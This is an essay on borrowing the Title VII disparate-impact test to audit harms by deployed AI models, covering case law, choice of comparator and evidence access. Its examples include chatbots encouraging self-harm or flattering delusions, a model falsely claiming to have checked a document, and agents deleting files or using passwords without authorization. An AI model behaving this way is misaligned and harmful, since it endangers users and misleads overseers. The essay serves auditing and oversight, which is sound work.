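# Using the three-step disparate-impact test to audit harmful behavior in deployed AI

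## The three-step test and the audit question

Disparate impact is a doctrine of United States civil rights law. It can make a rule unlawful because the rule harms a legally protected group, such as women or Black workers, more than others, even if the rule is neutral on its face and nobody intended it to discriminate. Courts decide these cases in three steps. First, the challenger shows that a particular practice causes the unequal harm. The defendant then tries to justify the practice. If the defendant succeeds, the challenger can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same purpose with less of that harm.

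The doctrine grew out of disputes over hiring tests and promotion rules, and it legally applies only to discrimination, but its three questions are more general. An examiner who finds that a widely used AI model sometimes encourages people to hurt themselves will also want to know how much harm there is and what causes it, whether the developer has a good reason for the design, and whether a better design was available. Whether the legal sequence can organize such an examination depends on details that the short version leaves out, chiefly who has to prove what. Courts and Congress worked out those details over twenty years of argument.

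### From Griggs to the 1991 Act

The Supreme Court created the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a power station in Draper, North Carolina. The company had employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. In 1965 it dropped that restriction but required a high school diploma to transfer out of Labor. On July 2, 1965, the day the ban on employment discrimination in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect, the company also began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests for any job outside Labor. A little later it let existing employees without a diploma transfer if they passed a general intelligence test and a test of mechanical comprehension. It set the pass marks near the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have screened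 out about half of those graduates.

Thirteen of the fourteen Black employees at the Draper plant took the case to the Supreme Court. The figures supporting them, in a footnote to the opinion (reprinted by FindLaw), came from outside the plant. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate matter before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers had passed a battery that included the same two tests the plant used. The lower court had already agreed that white workers did far better on the requirements, and with gaps that wide the Supreme Court did not require more evidence. An auditor who has data only on another population is in a similar position, though the gaps are usually smaller.

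The Court of Appeals had upheld the company's diploma and test requirements because it found no discriminatory purpose behind them. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that an employer who uses one has to show a business need for it. Duke Power could not show one. A vice president testified that the company expected the requirements to improve the overall quality of the work force, but nobody had meaningfully studied whether they did, and white employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to perform well and win promotions. The company's good intentions, which included paying two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school, did not make the rule lawful.

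The first two steps come from *Griggs*, and the third comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). That case concerned hiring tests at a paper mill, and the opinion mostly deals with how an employer proves that a test predicts job performance. The Court added that even if the employer proved this, a challenger could still show that other selection devices "without a similarly undesirable racial effect" would serve the employer's interest. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, point out that the Court made this remark in passing, and that it was in tension with the practice of some lower courts, which had required the employer to show, as part of its own justification, that no acceptable alternative existed. The Court left it to the challenger to find an alternative but never expressly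 rejected the older approach, so it is still open to argument who should search.

*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) then made disparate-impact cases much harder to win. Two companies ran salmon canneries in remote Alaska. Filipino and Alaska Native workers held most of the unskilled jobs on the canning lines, and white workers held most of the other jobs, nearly all of which paid more. The line workers blamed nepotism, rehire preferences and separate hiring channels, among other things. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that plaintiffs had to tie the disparity to specific practices, one by one. The employer only had to produce evidence of a business justification, and the practice did not have to be "essential" or "indispensable". Any alternative had to be "equally effective", and its cost counted against it.

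Developers of AI systems could make the same complaint as the majority, which argued that if a racial imbalance alone were enough, any employer with a racially lopsided department would have to mount an expensive defense of all its hiring methods, and many would adopt quotas to stay out of court. Justice Blackmun replied in dissent that plaintiffs could not prove the effect of each practice separately on facts like these, so requiring them to do so would in effect immunize the canneries.

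President George H. W. Bush vetoed Congress's first bill in 1990 over the charge that it would promote quotas. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 was a compromise that kept the requirement to identify a specific practice but rejected the lighter burden on employers. The Federal Judicial Center's *Major Issues in the Federal Law of Employment Discrimination*, a guide from the federal courts' research agency, describes the outcome as a return to the law before *Wards Cove*, including its ambiguities.

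### What the statute requires

The test is now in section 2000e-2(k) of Title 42 of the U.S. Code. At step one, the complaining party must demonstrate that the employer "uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact". But if the elements of a decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as a single practice. At step two, the employer must demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", unless it demonstrates that the practice does not cause the disparity. At step three, the complaining party wins by demonstrating an "alternative employment practice" that the employer "refuses to adopt".

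The statute does not specify how good the alternative has to be, only that the demonstration must follow "the law as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. The Federal Judicial Center notes that it is doubtful whether this backdating changed anything, since *Albemarle* had already put the third step on the plaintiff and had given little guidance on how to satisfy it. The employer's standard is also unclear. *Griggs* referred both to "business necessity", which sounds demanding, and to a relation to job performance, which sounds easier to show, and Congress wrote both phrases into the Act. Anyone who borrows this test gets a clear order of questions and a clear assignment of burdens, but incomplete standards at steps two and three.

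The Act assigns the burdens through the word "demonstrate", which it defines as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion. The burden of production is a duty to offer some evidence on a point. The burden of persuasion is a duty to convince the decision-maker, so the side that bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The complaining party bears both burdens at steps one and three, and the employer bears both at step two.

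Suppose a warehouse requires applicants to lift fifty pounds, and far more women than men fail. A supervisor testifies that staff sometimes have to clear fallen crates by hand. That is some evidence of a business need, so the warehouse has met its burden of production. If it had offered no evidence, it would have lost the point immediately. Two workers then testify that a machine always clears the crates, and the judge finds the two accounts equally believable. Under *Wards Cove* the women lose, because the burden of persuasion stays with them throughout. The 1991 Act puts that burden on the employer, so under the Act the warehouse loses.

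A different sequence, from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), looks confusingly similar. It serves claims of disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, usually against one person. A rejected applicant shows that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified, that the employer turned him down, and that it kept looking for people with his qualifications. The employer then has to state a legitimate reason, which is a light burden of production and nothing more. The applicant must finally prove that the reason was a pretext and that discrimination was the real one. Each move closes in on a motive, and the burden of persuasion stays with the applicant throughout. That makes it a poor model for examining software. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, observes that the intent of an AI system may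 be impossible to discern while its outcomes are easy to observe. (The chapter is about decisions such as hiring. Outcomes inside private conversations are a good deal harder to see.)

Motive still plays a small part in disparate-impact law too. *Albemarle* treated a workable alternative as evidence that the employer's tests were a "pretext", and the Federal Judicial Center describes a long-running uncertainty about the doctrine's purpose. On a narrow reading, it catches hidden discrimination that a plaintiff cannot quite prove, while on a broad reading it discourages practices with bad effects, whatever the motive. Only the broad reading is much use to an auditor of AI systems, because a developer may be entirely sincere and still have shipped a model that does avoidable harm.

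Title VII covers only employment, but close variants of the test exist for housing under the Fair Housing Act and for lending under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Black and colleagues describe broadly the same three steps in all three fields, though the statutes differ and the authorities that interpret them do not always agree. Critics such as Morenoff (2026) now contest disparate-impact liability under Title VII itself. This dispute affects the doctrine's legal force more than its use for organizing evidence.

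### The audit question

An auditor examines a system against stated criteria and must report whether it meets them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a deployed one is already available to users as a chatbot or as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. The auditor of a deployed frontier model examines a specific version running with specific instructions and safeguards.

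The harms considered here do not depend on anyone's race or sex. A chatbot may encourage a user who talks about self-harm. It may flatter a user who has delusional beliefs, agreeing with each one until the user holds them more firmly. It may deceive people, for instance by reporting that it checked a document it never opened. An agent told to tidy one folder may delete files in another, or use a password without authorization. An auditor can define each of these behaviors and estimate its harm rate, meaning the share of conversations, users or tasks in which it occurs.

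Existing work on disparate impact and algorithms does not settle whether the three steps can keep an audit like that rigorous when there is no protected group to compare with anyone else. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter and the work of Black and colleagues are both about discrimination, so extending the steps to other harms is an argument by analogy, and each step needs its own defense.

The first step changes the most, because disparate impact is a comparison between groups of people. If a model encouraged self-harm equally often among men and women, and among users of every race, a civil rights plaintiff could not show a disparate impact, however high the rate. The natural substitute is to compare the harm rate of the challenged version with that of an earlier version, a different setting or some other baseline. In discrimination law the inequality is itself the injury that the statute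 addresses, while a gap between two versions of a chatbot is evidence that a design choice made things worse. Whether the behavior is harmful at all has to be judged by the audit's criteria, which someone must write beforehand.

Step two is also harder to apply to a general-purpose model. "Job related for the position in question" assumes a specific position, such as coal handler, whose actual duties a court could examine. A general-purpose model has no single job, so unless the developer commits to a stated purpose for the challenged feature, the developer can nearly always point to some use it serves. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter reports scholars' related concern that companies in discrimination cases will easily show business necessity, because an AI system is designed to be good at predicting whatever legitimate target they trained it on. A developer could make much the same argument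 about a chatbot trained to please its users.

Even so, the division of labor seems worth having. A developer does not have to defend its whole product because of one bad transcript, which is roughly the protection the *Wards Cove* majority wanted for employers. But once a challenger has shown that a specific practice raises the harm rate, the developer needs more than a general assurance, like the one Duke Power's vice president offered, that the practice makes the product better. A sound justification does not end the inquiry either, because a safer design might have served the same purpose equally well.

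| Step | Under Title VII | In an audit of a deployed model | Who must persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm | A particular employment practice causes a disparate impact | A specific model version or design choice causes a higher harm rate than a stated comparator | Challenger |
| 2. Justification | The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | The practice serves a real and stated need of the product or its users | Employer; developer |
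| 3. Alternative | Another practice would serve the same purpose with less disparity, and the employer refuses to adopt it | Another feasible design would serve the same purpose with a lower harm rate, and the developer refuses to adopt it | Challenger |

A lawsuit has a separate plaintiff, defendant and judge, and the table has no obvious counterpart to this separation. In an audit, the same examiner may collect the evidence against a model, bear the burden of persuasion and decide whether that burden has been met. An audit team could have different people collect the evidence and judge it. A team too small for that can at least write down, before testing starts, what result would count as a prima facie case, the first showing that obliges the developer to answer.

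## Defining the practice and what to compare it with

Before measuring anything, an auditor has to write down which practice they suspect of causing the harm, just as Title VII requires plaintiffs to name a particular employment practice. An employer can explain why it uses a typing test much more easily than it can defend its hiring in general, and if a court finds the test unlawful, it is clear what has to change.

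The exception for inseparable processes depends on what the records can show. Suppose a company rejects some applicants after a written test, more after an interview and others after a reference check. Anyone with the records can see at which stage Black applicants drop out, so the plaintiff has to challenge a specific stage. If a committee instead reads everything together and records only a yes or a no, a plaintiff who convinces the court that the process can't be separated may challenge all of it as one practice.

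### The rule in court

In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), women who worked for Wal-Mart tried to combine some 1.5 million claims that the company left pay and promotion to local managers, who favored men. The U.S. Supreme Court did not let the claims proceed as a class action. As the law professors Kim and Eisler (2026) explain in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, the Court accepted that leaving decisions to managers can count as an employment practice, but held that the women had not shown a common way in which thousands of managers used their discretion. The Court did not decide whether Wal-Mart had discriminated. It also distinguished the case from one in which an employer gives every applicant the same biased test.

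The challenger must show that the practice they name caused the disparity. *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) concerned a state agency that allegedly awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but it required "robust causality" so that defendants are not held liable for racial disparities they did not create. An AI company could fairly ask for the same protection. People in distress may prefer its chatbot to others, in which case its logs would contain more conversations about self-harm even if the chatbot handled all of them well. The challenger therefore has to show that a choice the developer made raises the harm rate.

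*Mobley v. Workday* is a test of these rules on AI hiring software, which Workday sells to employers. Derek Mobley alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use the software and been rejected every time. In 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed him to notify other applicants aged forty and over so that they could join his age-discrimination claim (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*). Workday had objected that each employer decides whether to turn on the AI features and that their effect could differ between employers. Judge Lin held that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. She reasoned that whether this system disadvantages older people is a question common to all of the applicants, even if the effect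 is stronger at some employers than at others. She added that if the software merely applied criteria an employer had picked, it would be no different from a spreadsheet, and Workday would not be liable for the result.

Kim and Eisler treat the phrase "unified policy" as evidence that an algorithm is the kind of practice missing in *Dukes*. They read a lot into a preliminary order. Judge Lin applied a lenient standard, close to asking whether the allegations were plausible, and she left Workday free to show later that its AI does not operate in a unified way.

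Workday is now trying to show this. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company made two filings on November 10, 2026. In one, it opposes nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. In the other, it asks Judge Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that the plaintiffs are really attacking three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a resume with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch brings up past applicants for recruiters. Two different companies built them on different data, and each customer configures them. Judge Lin will hear both questions on March 9, 2027. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that she let related disability and California-law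 claims go ahead in June 2026, but no court has yet found that the software disadvantaged anyone.

One of Workday's arguments bears directly on causation. The company says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is the right comparison to make, since the feature is on in one group and off in the other. But statements from people who were turned down cannot settle it. For that, one would need the share of all applicants, by age, who got past the first screen at each kind of employer. (Workday also says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages.)

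In disputes over an AI model, the challenger will probably likewise describe one big practice and the developer many small ones, each with an effect too slight to prove. A sensible rule for an audit is to define the practice at the level where the developer could change it. "The chatbot is harmful" is too broad, but "the spring update, which trained the model on users' thumbs-up ratings" is about right, because the developer could withdraw that update or train the model differently.

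### Whether software suits the doctrine better than people do

Kim and Eisler think algorithms make civil rights law easier to enforce, and they base their case on three properties. Most legal scholars who have written on the subject think algorithms make it harder, because the models are opaque and learn from biased data.

An algorithm is consistent, in that it applies the same criteria to every input, whereas a manager may judge the same resume differently when tired. It is replicable, so an investigator can run it again with one detail changed and see what difference that makes. It is also flat, meaning that it has one set of inputs and one set of weights (the numbers it learned in training), with no competing motives to disentangle. A manager's decision mixes stated criteria with bias, office culture and mood, any of which might have produced the disparity. Kim and Eisler are not much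 concerned by the complaint that nobody understands an algorithm's weights, because human minds are opaque too and the first step of a disparate-impact case concerns only outcomes. They attribute the shortage of successful lawsuits to missing information.

This reasoning is persuasive for a program that scores resumes. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. One reason is that a chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same message can produce different replies. Kim and Eisler acknowledge this but argue that the replies come from a fixed distribution, so patterns across many replies are stable. They cite a study in which prominent language models evaluated about 361,000 resumes and produced consistent racial and gender disparities.

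Repeated sampling works well for common behavior but requires many more conversations for rare behavior. If a model encourages self-harm in one of every 200 conversations of a certain kind, an auditor who runs 200 of them still has a 37% chance of seeing no case. So a developer who replays a bad transcript five times and gets five harmless replies has little evidence that the model won't repeat the harm.

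Many chatbots keep notes from a user's earlier conversations and feed them back to the model, so the model receives different inputs from two people who type the same sentence. It is still consistent in the limited sense that it would treat two people with the same history alike. But an auditor who opens a fresh account tests only how the model treats a user with no history, and some harms, such as growing agreement with a person's delusions, may take weeks of conversation to appear.

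System prompts are standing instructions that a developer or business customer places before every conversation. A bank's help desk and a companionship app can run on the same model under very different instructions, so the harm rate of one may be a poor guide to the harm rate of the other. System prompts look much like Workday's configurable features. People use a layered system of model, instructions, memory and safety filters.

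A developer can usually separate the parts of the stack by experiment, for example by switching off memory, rerunning the same conversations and seeing whether the harm rate falls. An employer can't rerun past decisions to test the effect of a manager's mood. An outside auditor who has only the public app may be unable to separate any of the parts. The exception in Title VII suggests that it would be fair to let the auditor treat the whole product as the practice until the developer produces evidence that isolates a part. Even the developer can't easily separate the effects of some choices. If two new kinds of data went into the same training run, the only sure way to tell their effects apart is to train the model again.

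Replicating an audit also requires that the model still be available. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) checked how well an audit result holds up after a year. Facchini gave language models a startup pitch and a founder's profile and asked whether to invest and how much. In the main comparisons, only the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran this audit in September 2025, in September 2026 and again five weeks later, with 248,400 calls to models from five providers.

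Only one of the four models in the 2025 audit, a dated snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available a year later under the same name and by the same route. It received exactly the same prompts. In 2025 it offered founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders, and in 2026 it offered them €12,966 more. A premium for French names over White American ones had disappeared. The nine effects that Facchini measured differed between the two dates when tested together, but no single change passed the strictest statistical test. The evidence is therefore stronger for a shift in the overall pattern than for a change in any single effect. The cause is unclear, because OpenAI may have changed how it runs the model or put a different model behind the name, and the 2025 responses carried no record of which model had produced them.

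Providers' own documents describe both kinds of change. In October 2026, Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the old name kept working. In July 2026, Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model with the same weights and a new safety filter. Before retiring a model, providers promise anywhere from no notice to six months' notice. Facchini could compare promised and actual notice in two cases, and both times the provider gave three months' notice although its policy was six.

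Every call in the experiment was a single message with no memory or system prompt, so these results do not measure the effect of either. They do show that a model's name is not enough to identify a practice. An auditor also has to record the date, the settings, the system prompt, the state of any memory and the version identifier returned with each response. Facchini recommends recording the version and auditing again whenever the model changes. A broad finding may remain true for longer than a precise one. The preference for elite universities appeared in all sixteen runs of the main pitch, across every provider and date, although its size kept changing.

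### Choosing the comparator

A disparate-impact claim compares outcomes for one group with outcomes for another. But if an auditor finds that a chatbot encourages self-harm in 3 of every 1,000 relevant conversations, that finding doesn't come with a second rate to compare it to.

The comparison is harder than it sounds, because courts must also decide what share of the places a group would have had without the challenged rule. That question is now before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), which concerns four selective middle school programs in Maryland. Parents say the school system changed its admissions rules to admit fewer Asian American students. They are suing under the Constitution for intentional discrimination, not under Title VII for disparate impact, but the case directly raises the question of which baseline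 to use.

On October 19, 2026, the justices agreed to decide a narrow question about admissions rules that don't mention race. They will say whether someone who calls such a rule discriminatory has to prove an "aggregate disparate impact", meaning that the group as a whole did worse than its share of the applicants would predict. The parents had asked the broader question of whether they had to show any disparate impact before a court could consider evidence of intent. Their opening brief is due on December 10, and the school system's is due on January 19, 2027.

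The parents' lawyers describe how the choice of baseline can affect a court's ruling. Roper, Kieser and colleagues, in their *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, report that Asian American students received 45.6% of the invitations to one science program in the three years before the first change in admissions criteria, and 31.5% in the three years after. The district court compared acceptance rates before and after the change, and saw no real dispute that the new criteria had disproportionately hurt Asian American students. After the school system replaced those criteria with a lottery, the same court compared the students' share of admissions with their share of applicants and dismissed the case. By that measure, they were not underrepresented among those admitted, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026).

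A federal court in Boston has instead used the district's school-age population as the baseline, and the appeals courts covering New York and Pennsylvania do not require an aggregate benchmark. When the Supreme Court declined to hear an earlier case of this kind, Justice Alito dissented, arguing that the applicant-pool baseline lets officials discriminate against any group that still does better than the others.

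An audit has more baselines to choose from, and their results can differ just as sharply. In the table below, where all the rates are invented, the challenged version of a chatbot encourages self-harm in 3 of every 1,000 test conversations.

| Comparator | Rate per 1,000 | The challenged version, at 3 per 1,000, is | Tends to favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 2 | Worse | Developers whose last model was bad |
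| Rival model | 6 | Better | Developers in a careless industry |
| Human professional | 1 | Worse | Challengers, where professionals are careful |
| No AI | 0 | Worse | Challengers, if the audit counts only what the model wrote |
| Fixed ceiling | 5 | Within the limit | Whoever chose the number |

Comparing a model with its previous version comes closest to isolating a cause, especially if the two differ in only one design choice. But this comparison favors developers with a poor record, since a rate of 15 harmful conversations per 1,000 looks good if the last model's rate was 20. It can also miss gradual worsening. If the rate grows by a tenth with each release, an auditor may never find a difference large enough to report, yet after ten releases the rate is about 2.6 times what it was. A first model has no previous version, and a later model's previous version may no longer be available,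 as happened with three of the four models in Facchini's 2025 audit.

Auditors can run the same test conversations on a rival model on the same day, and its rate of harmful behavior suggests what other companies can achieve with similar technology. Justice Alito's objection also applies here, because a model that starts out far safer than its competitors could get steadily worse and still pass. Comparing rivals also can't reveal a fault that they all share. Every provider's model in Facchini's study preferred founders from elite universities, so comparing them shows only which ones had the stronger preference.

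Many people who write to a chatbot late at night would not otherwise be talking to a counselor, which complicates using a human professional as the standard for medical or psychological conversations, even though it seems the natural choice. In other work, the human standard may be low. People copying figures between spreadsheets make many mistakes, so the comparison could favor the developer. Measuring the human rate also reintroduces the inconsistent judgment that Kim and Eisler were glad to avoid.

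If the comparison is with no AI at all, every real model fails, because the rate of encouraging self-harm without a chatbot is zero by definition. For a fair test, the auditor has to compare what happens to people with and without access to the model, instead of counting what the model writes. The result might favor the developer if the model talks more people out of self-harm than into it. But this comparison already weighs benefit against harm, which is too much to include in the first step.

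A fixed ceiling needs no second system for comparison, and it can catch both slow decline and faults that a whole industry shares. But it cannot show that any particular practice caused the harm. Someone also has to choose the ceiling, and a developer who chooses it has an interest in setting it high.

Real measurements can conflict in the same way as the invented ones. On September 14, 2026, Facchini measured the elite-university premium in several models at once. OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave founders from elite universities €24,987 more on average. The figure for GPT-4.1 was €12,966, and for a DeepSeek model it was €75,055. The newer OpenAI model thus had almost twice the premium of its predecessor and a third of its rival's. (The difference from the predecessor did not hold up after a correction for the number of tests, and Facchini does not claim that the premium is unfair.)

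No court has ruled on which comparator fits a harm rate, so the choice should follow from the purpose of step one, where the challenger must prove that a practice causes harm. The best comparator for this is the same version with the challenged feature switched off, and the next best is the previous version. The other candidates differ from the challenged model in too many ways to isolate a cause. A fixed ceiling is still useful as a second check, to catch a high rate that no comparison between versions would reveal. A rival's rate is more useful at step three, as a sign that a safer design is feasible, while comparisons with a human professional and with no AI may help a developer explain at step two what the product is good for. The auditor should put the choice in writing before the first test, because anyone who chooses from that table afterwards can select the comparator that produces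 the verdict they want.

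## Getting evidence that the developer holds

The best comparison for step one is between the deployed model and the same model with the suspected feature switched off, and often only the developer can run it. The developer also holds the conversation logs, its own test results and the messages in which staff argued over the feature. People who sue over hiring or lending software also depend on the defendant for evidence, and courts have decided few of their cases.

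### Why so few suits get that far

Kim and Eisler argue that existing law could handle these cases if people brought them. But many people who apply for a job, an apartment or a loan don't know that an algorithm processed the application. Those who suspect it can't see which program in a chain of intake screening, resume parsing and final scoring turned them down. Derek Mobley had more evidence of automation than most applicants, because his rejections often arrived outside business hours, and one came less than an hour after he applied.

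Even an applicant who knows about the software sees only their own result, and showing a disparity requires the results of many applicants, grouped by race, sex or age. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) describes a similar problem in Europe. An algorithm gives none of the signs of prejudice that a person often gives, so the victim may never have a reason to complain.

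Some of the cases that are filed end in settlements. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accused iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, of using software that automatically rejected older applicants, and the company settled for $365,000 in 2023. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054 in 2022 to settle a case about discriminatory housing advertisements. No court ruled in either case on how the three steps apply to an algorithm.

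Kim and Eisler treat the legal obstacles as secondary. These include limits on who may sue, trade-secret objections and doubts about whether a software vendor is liable. That ranking is hard to check, because nobody can count the lawsuits that people never thought of filing. Their reforms are all meant to produce information, and none changes what counts as discrimination.

They would let testers sue over algorithms. Civil rights groups have long sent people to ask about apartments they did not want, to see whether landlords treat Black and white applicants differently. In 1982 the Supreme Court allowed a tester who had received false information to sue. A tester of an algorithm would submit invented applicant profiles. The iTutorGroup case began in roughly this way. According to the Commission, a rejected applicant sent the same application with a later date of birth and got an interview.

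They would also require employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms to report outcomes by protected group, much as many employers already report the race and sex of their workforce. Finally, regulators would have the right to demand aggregate results, but not source code or trade secrets.

Testing carries over to chatbots most easily, because a researcher can pose as a distressed user. Reporting is harder, because an employer already knows whom it rejected, but a chatbot developer has no ready-made count of the conversations in which its model encouraged self-harm. Someone has to define the behavior and build a way to detect it, and two developers who did this differently could report different rates for models that behave identically. A regulator would therefore need to see the definition and some of the underlying cases, as well as the aggregate results.

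### What a judge can order

Plaintiffs who sue can use discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure let a party ask for anything relevant to a claim or defense, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged. That can include databases, internal emails and sworn testimony from employees. If a company refuses, the plaintiffs can ask the judge to order it to comply. If the company disobeys the order, the judge may treat the disputed fact as proved against it.

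Companies often object that a request would expose trade secrets, but a judge can still order disclosure. The judge weighs the requesting party's need for the material against the harm of disclosing it, and commonly issues a protective order that restricts who may see it. For example, the order may allow only outside lawyers and experts to read certain files, or require an expert to inspect source code on a computer with no internet connection. The plaintiff usually gets the evidence without the public seeing it, and the next plaintiff may have to request it again.

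The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to use chatbot logs to examine how ChatGPT used their articles. In November 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details from 20 million conversations and hand them over. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, objecting that the rest were private and irrelevant. The judge decided that the protective order and the removal of identifying details would protect users' privacy well enough. An auditor would want the full sample for the same reason as the publishers, because otherwise the auditor would have to trust the developer to find every harmful conversation.

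Discovery doesn't help someone who has too little evidence to start a lawsuit. It also doesn't help most auditors of AI models, who have no judge to turn to and see only what a contract or a regulator obliges the developer to show them.

### What each kind of evidence is good for

| Evidence | What an auditor can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries from outside | How the public product responds to chosen conversations | How often real users have such conversations, and which part of the product causes a bad reply |
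| Aggregate production statistics | The harm rate in real use, and whether it changed after an update | Whether the developer defined and detected the harm properly |
| Conversation logs | What led up to a harmful reply, sometimes over weeks | What the user did afterwards |
| Internal tests and staff | What happens when the developer switches a feature off, and what it knew before release | Whether the developer showed only its favorable tests |

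Unlike the other three kinds of evidence, outside queries produce results that the developer doesn't select, so they are a useful check on the rest. If outsiders find 3 harmful replies in every 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and the developer's statistics show almost none in real use, either the test conversations are unlike real ones or the developer's detector is missing cases. Reading a sample of logs could show which explanation is right.

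The developer's internal tests are the most direct evidence of cause, and its staff can explain the ones it did not publish. Apollo Research evaluates AI models for deceptive behavior. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model as much as on the model itself, and that an outsider who tests only the final version cannot see those procedures and controls. Staff may also raise concerns without being asked. OpenAI tells employees that they may report concerns to government agencies, including the California Attorney General, but a private auditor needs separate permission to interview them.

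The confidence an auditor expresses in a finding should depend on how much of this evidence they have seen. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to convey that confidence in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want audits to cover risks including facilitation of self-harm, psychosis that AI induces or enables, and agents that delete critical files.

At level 1, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system. They can query several versions, read the model's written reasoning and switch some safety filters on and off, but they take most of what the company tells them on trust. They can find glaring failures, but not gaps between what the company's documents describe and what its staff do, or anything the company deliberately hides. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000.

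Level 2 takes months and costs perhaps $1 million or more. Auditors interview staff, read records of past incidents and decisions, rerun some of the company's own tests, and check that the model they examined is the one the public uses. These checks can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, though probably not a sophisticated fraud. Level 3 adds full access to the models and continuous monitoring over several years. Level 4 is meant to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors. When the paper appeared in January 2026, early pilots had reached level 1, and levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

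For the harms considered here, level 1 would support a modest finding at step one, for example that a particular filter lowers the harm rate in test conversations. Level 2 comes closer to what an auditor needs because it lets the auditor remove every safeguard and examine the effect. But Brundage and colleagues do not list real users' conversations as typical access at either level. An auditor who wants to know how often people encounter a harm in daily use would have to negotiate for those conversations, or at least for statistics drawn from them.

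### What auditors saw in 2026

Access grew during 2026, mostly through voluntary agreements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to examine the risk that AI agents inside the companies could act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where marked, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A reviewer invited by a company can also publish an unwelcome finding. In May, METR (2026) used non-public material to review an Anthropic report that rated one category of catastrophic risk as very low, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

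In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators with employee-level access. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton soon set out conditions for such arrangements. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and internal tools, but kept the right to redact some findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

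Anthropic used that right heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on redacted material, but readers can't judge whether that material supports the conclusions.

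OpenAI's program looks narrower. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November by the nonprofit lab Transluce, describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's staff may use a few models, read their raw reasoning, and study selected tests and many transcripts from training and evaluation runs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

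The agreement does let Transluce publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. This is an improvement on the sample contract terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which treated the agreement's own terms as confidential and required OpenAI's written approval before publication.

The scope of an audit can also shrink after the parties have signed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI studying training, evaluations and internal use. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that by early December Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had reduced this to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called that a mischaracterization.

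Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have told the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

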